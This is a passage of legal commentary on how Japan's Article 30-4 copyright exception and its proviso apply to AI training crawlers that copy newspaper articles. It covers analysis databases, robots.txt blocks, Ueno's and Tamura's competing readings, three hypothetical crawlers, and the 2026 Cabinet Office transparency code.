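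Tamura opposes using the proviso in this way. Article 47-5 excludes knowing use of infringing copies and Article 30-4 does not, so he infers that lawmakers did not want developers to check every source. He adds that people upload a great deal of material without permission and that owners often tolerate it. His argument is convincing for a general crawl of the web, but much less so for a developer who goes to a known pirate site for a particular set of manga, because avoiding one site would hardly interfere with large-scale processing.

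## Databases sold for analysis and websites that block crawlers

It is agreed that the proviso applies when a developer copies an analysis database that is on sale instead of paying for it. But few developers would need to copy the database directly. A newspaper may sell its articles to analysts in an organised form while showing the same articles on its website, where a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, can copy them one at a time. The Subcommittee considered whether someone who gathers enough of those pages has in effect copied the database, and thought this possible in two situations.

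### From web pages to a database

In one situation, a site shows articles to readers and also sells access to an analysis database through an API, which lets a customer's software request data in a structured form. According to the passage that Ueno quotes, the exception may not cover someone who avoids the fee by copying articles from the web pages for analysis, if the copied set contains original expression of the database. To meet that condition, the set must reproduce something creative about the database as a whole; it is not enough that each article is creative.

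The other situation concerns a database that is not yet on sale. A website uses technical measures to block AI training crawlers, and its owner has previously made analysis databases or sold licences. This may imply that the owner plans to sell an analysis database that includes the site's data. If so, a developer who circumvents the measures and collects a large volume of data to copy the database for AI training may be obstructing its future market.

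Ueno says that this part of the text provoked very intense argument from the fifth meeting, in December 2023, and that repeated redrafting left it hard to understand. He therefore gives readers several cautions, all of which narrow the passage's scope. This fits his general view of the proviso, but most of the cautions follow closely from the passage's wording.

### Why refusal is not enough

Article 30-4 has no opt-out, so a newspaper cannot remove its articles from the exception just by telling developers not to use them. Asahi and Nikkei allege that Perplexity ignored robots.txt, but that alone would not stop the exception from applying.

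A robots.txt file is a text file that lists the pages a website's owner wants crawlers to avoid. Crawler operators can choose whether to obey it. The Subcommittee treats such a block as evidence that the owner plans to sell a database. It is weak evidence on its own, because owners also block crawlers to save server capacity or because they object to AI. That is presumably why the Subcommittee also considers what the owner has sold or licensed in the past.

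If a site has no block, a crawler has nothing to circumvent, and there is one less reason to infer that the owner plans a sale. The owner could still rely on the paid-API case, which does not mention a block. A partial block is more ambiguous. A publisher that blocks every training crawler except those of paying customers seems to be protecting a market, but one that blocks a single company may only have a dispute with that company. A crawler that the file does not name has arguably circumvented nothing.

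Newspaper publishers want robots.txt to have greater effect. In June 2025, the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association's *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025) repeated its position that AI services should obtain consent before training on news. It described robots.txt as an easy, clear way to refuse that places little burden on developers. The point about burden is a good one, and it is close to Tamura's reason for applying the proviso to developers who ignore standard signals, but it supports a broader proviso than Ueno accepts.

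The Subcommittee noted in 2024 that some developers already obeyed machine-readable blocks voluntarily, and that some accepted requests to remove works from future training data sets. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have since announced support for a common robots.txt entry that lets a site state its wishes about AI training to all of them at once, according to ITmedia NEWS's *AI学習への利用拒否をrobots.txtで一括指定へ OpenAIやGoogleなどが対応表明* (2026). This should make refusals more effective, but it may also make a block weaker evidence that the site owner plans to sell a database, since adding one takes only a line of text.

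### Whether the crawler has copied an analysis database

Ueno first notes that the publisher's product must be a database work under Article 12-2 of the Act, which requires creativity in the selection or systematic arrangement of its information. An archive's size or cost alone does not meet this requirement.

The product must also be organised so that people can easily analyse a large volume of its information. A footnote in the General Understanding gives examples of licences and APIs that companies offer for text and data mining, but says that whether each involves an analysis database must be decided case by case. It also records an opinion, which Ueno also expressed at the December 2023 meeting, that an ordinary article database does not qualify simply because its owner licenses it for analysis.

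This requirement is demanding, and a publisher could fairly object to it. If AI companies pay for an ordinary archive, unpaid copying costs the publisher as much income as it would if the archive were better labeled. Matsushita, who would count income from any market for non-enjoyment uses, has less reason to make this distinction. Ueno would have to answer the objection from the provision's history.

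If the product qualifies, the scraped articles must also be similar enough to it. A crawler collects web pages, so it will often miss the labels and structure that make up a database's arrangement. The publisher will then have to rely on the selection. Ueno describes the creativity in a news database as choosing article topics from countless events, and says the scraped set must reach a comparable level of originality in its selection. He gives no number or percentage as a threshold. A simple one would not work, because a thousand routine reports may show less of the editors' judgment than a hundred carefully chosen ones.

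Proving this could be difficult, because the publisher has to identify what is creative about its selection and then show that the developer's data set reproduces it. The developer holds the data set, and may have filtered out duplicates and short articles or mixed in pages from thousands of other sites before training, which could make the publisher's selection hard to find.

Ueno also requires dependence, meaning that the copy must derive from the protected work and not resemble it by coincidence. He does not explain how this applies to a crawler that has visited the website but never the database. If the publisher puts every article into both, the crawler arguably takes the database's selection from the website. If editors made a separate selection for the database, and the website does not reveal it, dependence is harder to establish.

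The problem is greater for a database that the owner only plans to sell. The Subcommittee's reasoning works best if the publisher has already compiled the database and only the sale lies in the future. A plan to compile one may suggest a future market, but the crawler has no work to reproduce until someone has made the selection.

### Which copyright the crawler infringes

Ueno insists that if the publisher proves all of this, the developer has infringed the copyright in the database but not the copyrights in the individual articles. The exception still covers each article, because the lost market is the one for the database.

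The draft before the Subcommittee at its last meeting, on 29 February 2024, said that the proviso might apply to someone who circumvented crawler-blocking measures, but did not say for which work. After Ueno commented repeatedly on the point, the final text added the words "in relation to the relevant database work".

Without those words, one could have read the passage as withdrawing the exception for the articles too. A publisher planning a database could then have used a block to control training on everything it published, which would have been close to an opt-out. The same distinction appears in a footnote, according to which obstructing the database's future market does not obstruct that of the works inside it. Ueno considers it important that this appears in the text as a "pointing out" and not an "opinion". The label suggests that the Subcommittee did not regard the statement as merely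 one side's view.

The distinction affects who can sue. A freelance journalist who kept the copyright in an article but has no share in the publisher's database gains nothing when the proviso protects that database. Even a publisher that owns both must prove that the developer copied the database, which is much harder than proving that it copied an article.

For this reason, Ueno criticises the "Checklist & Guidance on AI and Copyright" that the Agency for Cultural Affairs issued on 31 July 2024. On page 41, the agency tells creators that they can legally prevent unauthorised training on works they put online by having a collection that includes those works sold or licensed as a database for AI training. Ueno objects that, under the General Understanding, these creators still cannot use the copyright in their own works to prohibit training.

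The advice is partly right. An illustrator who sells a creatively selected and well-organised database might be able to stop someone from copying most of it, but could not stop a developer from copying a few of the pictures for training. And a database of everything the illustrator has drawn may involve no creative selection. A creator who followed the advice on page 41 could spend money on a data set and still be unable to prevent the copying they wanted to stop.

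### A newspaper and three crawlers

A hypothetical newspaper has 100,000 articles on its website. Its editors have chosen 20,000 of them as a record of Japanese business and labelled each by company, industry and type of event. The newspaper sells this collection to analysts through an API. The example assumes that the collection is an analysis database and that the developers who crawl the site have no enjoyment purpose. It also assumes that their crawlers run on servers in Japan, which the Subcommittee treats as one factor in favour of applying Japanese copyright law.

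One crawler takes 300 articles from the website. Even if all of them are also in the database, they make up only 1.5 per cent of it and probably do not reproduce the editors' selection. The developer can rely on Article 30-4 and does not have to pay for the API. The newspaper would have a better argument if its editors had grouped those 300 articles in the database as, say, a guide to corporate scandals, because that group might itself be a creative selection.

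Another crawler copies 19,000 of the 20,000 business articles and little else. If the developer relied on the database's selection, the proviso probably applies. In that case, the developer has infringed only the copyright in the database, because the exception still covers copying the 19,000 articles as individual works.

The newspaper may not have to wait until the crawler has finished. Article 112(1) lets a copyright owner seek a court order against anyone who is infringing or is likely to. Ueno reasons that if the collection is sufficiently likely to end in a copy of the analysis database, it already puts the database's copyright at risk, so the owner can ask a court to stop it. Suppose the newspaper's server logs show that the crawler has taken 4,000 business articles and is adding 1,000 a day. It would reach 19,000 in 15 days, so the newspaper would have good reason to apply at once.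 The newspaper would still need evidence that the crawler was likely to continue, which it would not have if the logs showed that the crawler took 300 articles and left.

The result is less clear if the second crawler copies the whole website. Its copy includes all 20,000 articles in the database, but they make up only a fifth of the total. The newspaper can argue that the developer has copied everything its editors selected. The developer can reply that the selection has disappeared, because nothing in the data set separates the chosen articles from the other 80,000. A test that protects selection could therefore let a developer escape liability by copying more, which would be odd. The newspaper's best response may be to rely on Ueno's description of the selection as a choice among events in the world, since the full website reflects that choice too.

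A third hypothetical crawler ignores a different newspaper's robots.txt block on training crawlers and copies all 100,000 articles. The publisher has never made or licensed an analysis database and does not plan to. Under the Subcommittee's reasoning about databases, the proviso does not apply, because there is no database whose market the copying could harm. Tamura would probably conclude that the proviso does apply, because the crawler could have obeyed a standard signal automatically. The publisher might also have a contract claim if the developer had agreed to terms that forbid crawling, because Japanese law does not bar contracts from overriding the exception.

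Treating the lost sale of a database as the relevant harm means that copying 19,000 articles can infringe copyright, while evading a block to copy 100,000 does not. Someone who finds this result unacceptable has a reason to prefer Tamura's reading or to ask the Diet for an opt-out.

### What the 2026 disclosure code reveals

To use these tests, a publisher has to know what a developer copied. If the publisher can identify the developer's crawler, its server logs may show how many pages the crawler requested. The logs do not show whether the developer got the same articles from another company's data set or what the developer kept for training.

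The government's new transparency code could help with this. In the *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, the Cabinet Office asks companies that offer generative AI to the public, including foreign companies that serve Japan, to disclose information about their training data and crawlers. The code is not legally binding and does not require companies to reveal trade secrets. A company that accepts it must either follow each principle or explain why it does not.

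Under the first principle, a company publishes an outline of the kinds of data it used, whether it crawled the web or obtained data from others, the names of its crawlers and when they collected data. It also reports how it handles paywalls and robots.txt, and whether it keeps training logs for a certain period. The sample disclosures in the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency* give only modest detail. The entry for web crawling reads only "Conducted", and a crawler's entry gives its name and the date from which it has collected data continuously. The samples don't list the websites crawled or give the number of articles collected.

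The second principle allows more specific questions from people who are taking or preparing legal action. They can give a company a URL and ask whether it is in the training data, provided the company can easily check. But in the typical example in the Cabinet Office's code, a creator supplies a page's address and learns whether its domain was crawled. According to a footnote, the principle is not meant for asking whether a particular work was collected. A third principle lets users ask similar questions when a system's output resembles material they have found online.

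The draft drew 2,161 comments, 99 of them from organisations. According to the government's summary, some respondents wanted the code to be compulsory, and some wanted the government to start preparing legislation if enough companies failed to comply. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, commented on a revised draft in August 2026 and welcomed the statements that the code was not binding and did not force companies to disclose trade secrets.

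春夏冬 (2026) reports in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* that five companies filed their responses on 26 October 2026, the first day they could. Google declined to answer questions about individual URLs. It said its models do not store the original data or URLs, it has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it used a particular URL, and disclosure could reveal trade secrets or security information. ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, also declined, saying it does not hold the URLs its training data came from. SB Intuitions, another Japanese developer, said it would answer to the extent it considered reasonable, given the records it had kept.

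According to the official filing form, the government secretariat confirms that a company is operating and has published its response, but does not check whether the response complies with the code.

The code therefore supplies some of the information that the database tests need, but not the number of articles taken, which is the most important part because similarity depends on it. Crawler names and collection dates would help the newspaper search its logs and find out whether a block was in place when a crawler visited. The newspaper could also compare those logs with a statement that the crawler obeys robots.txt. But it would get the same answer about its domain whether the developer had taken 300 articles or 19,000.

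The newspaper would probably need the developer's records for that. The Cabinet Office notes that parties to a lawsuit can put questions to each other under Article 163 of the Code of Civil Procedure and ask the court to order the production of documents under Article 221. These procedures could reveal what a data set contained, but only if the developer has kept the data set or a record of its contents.
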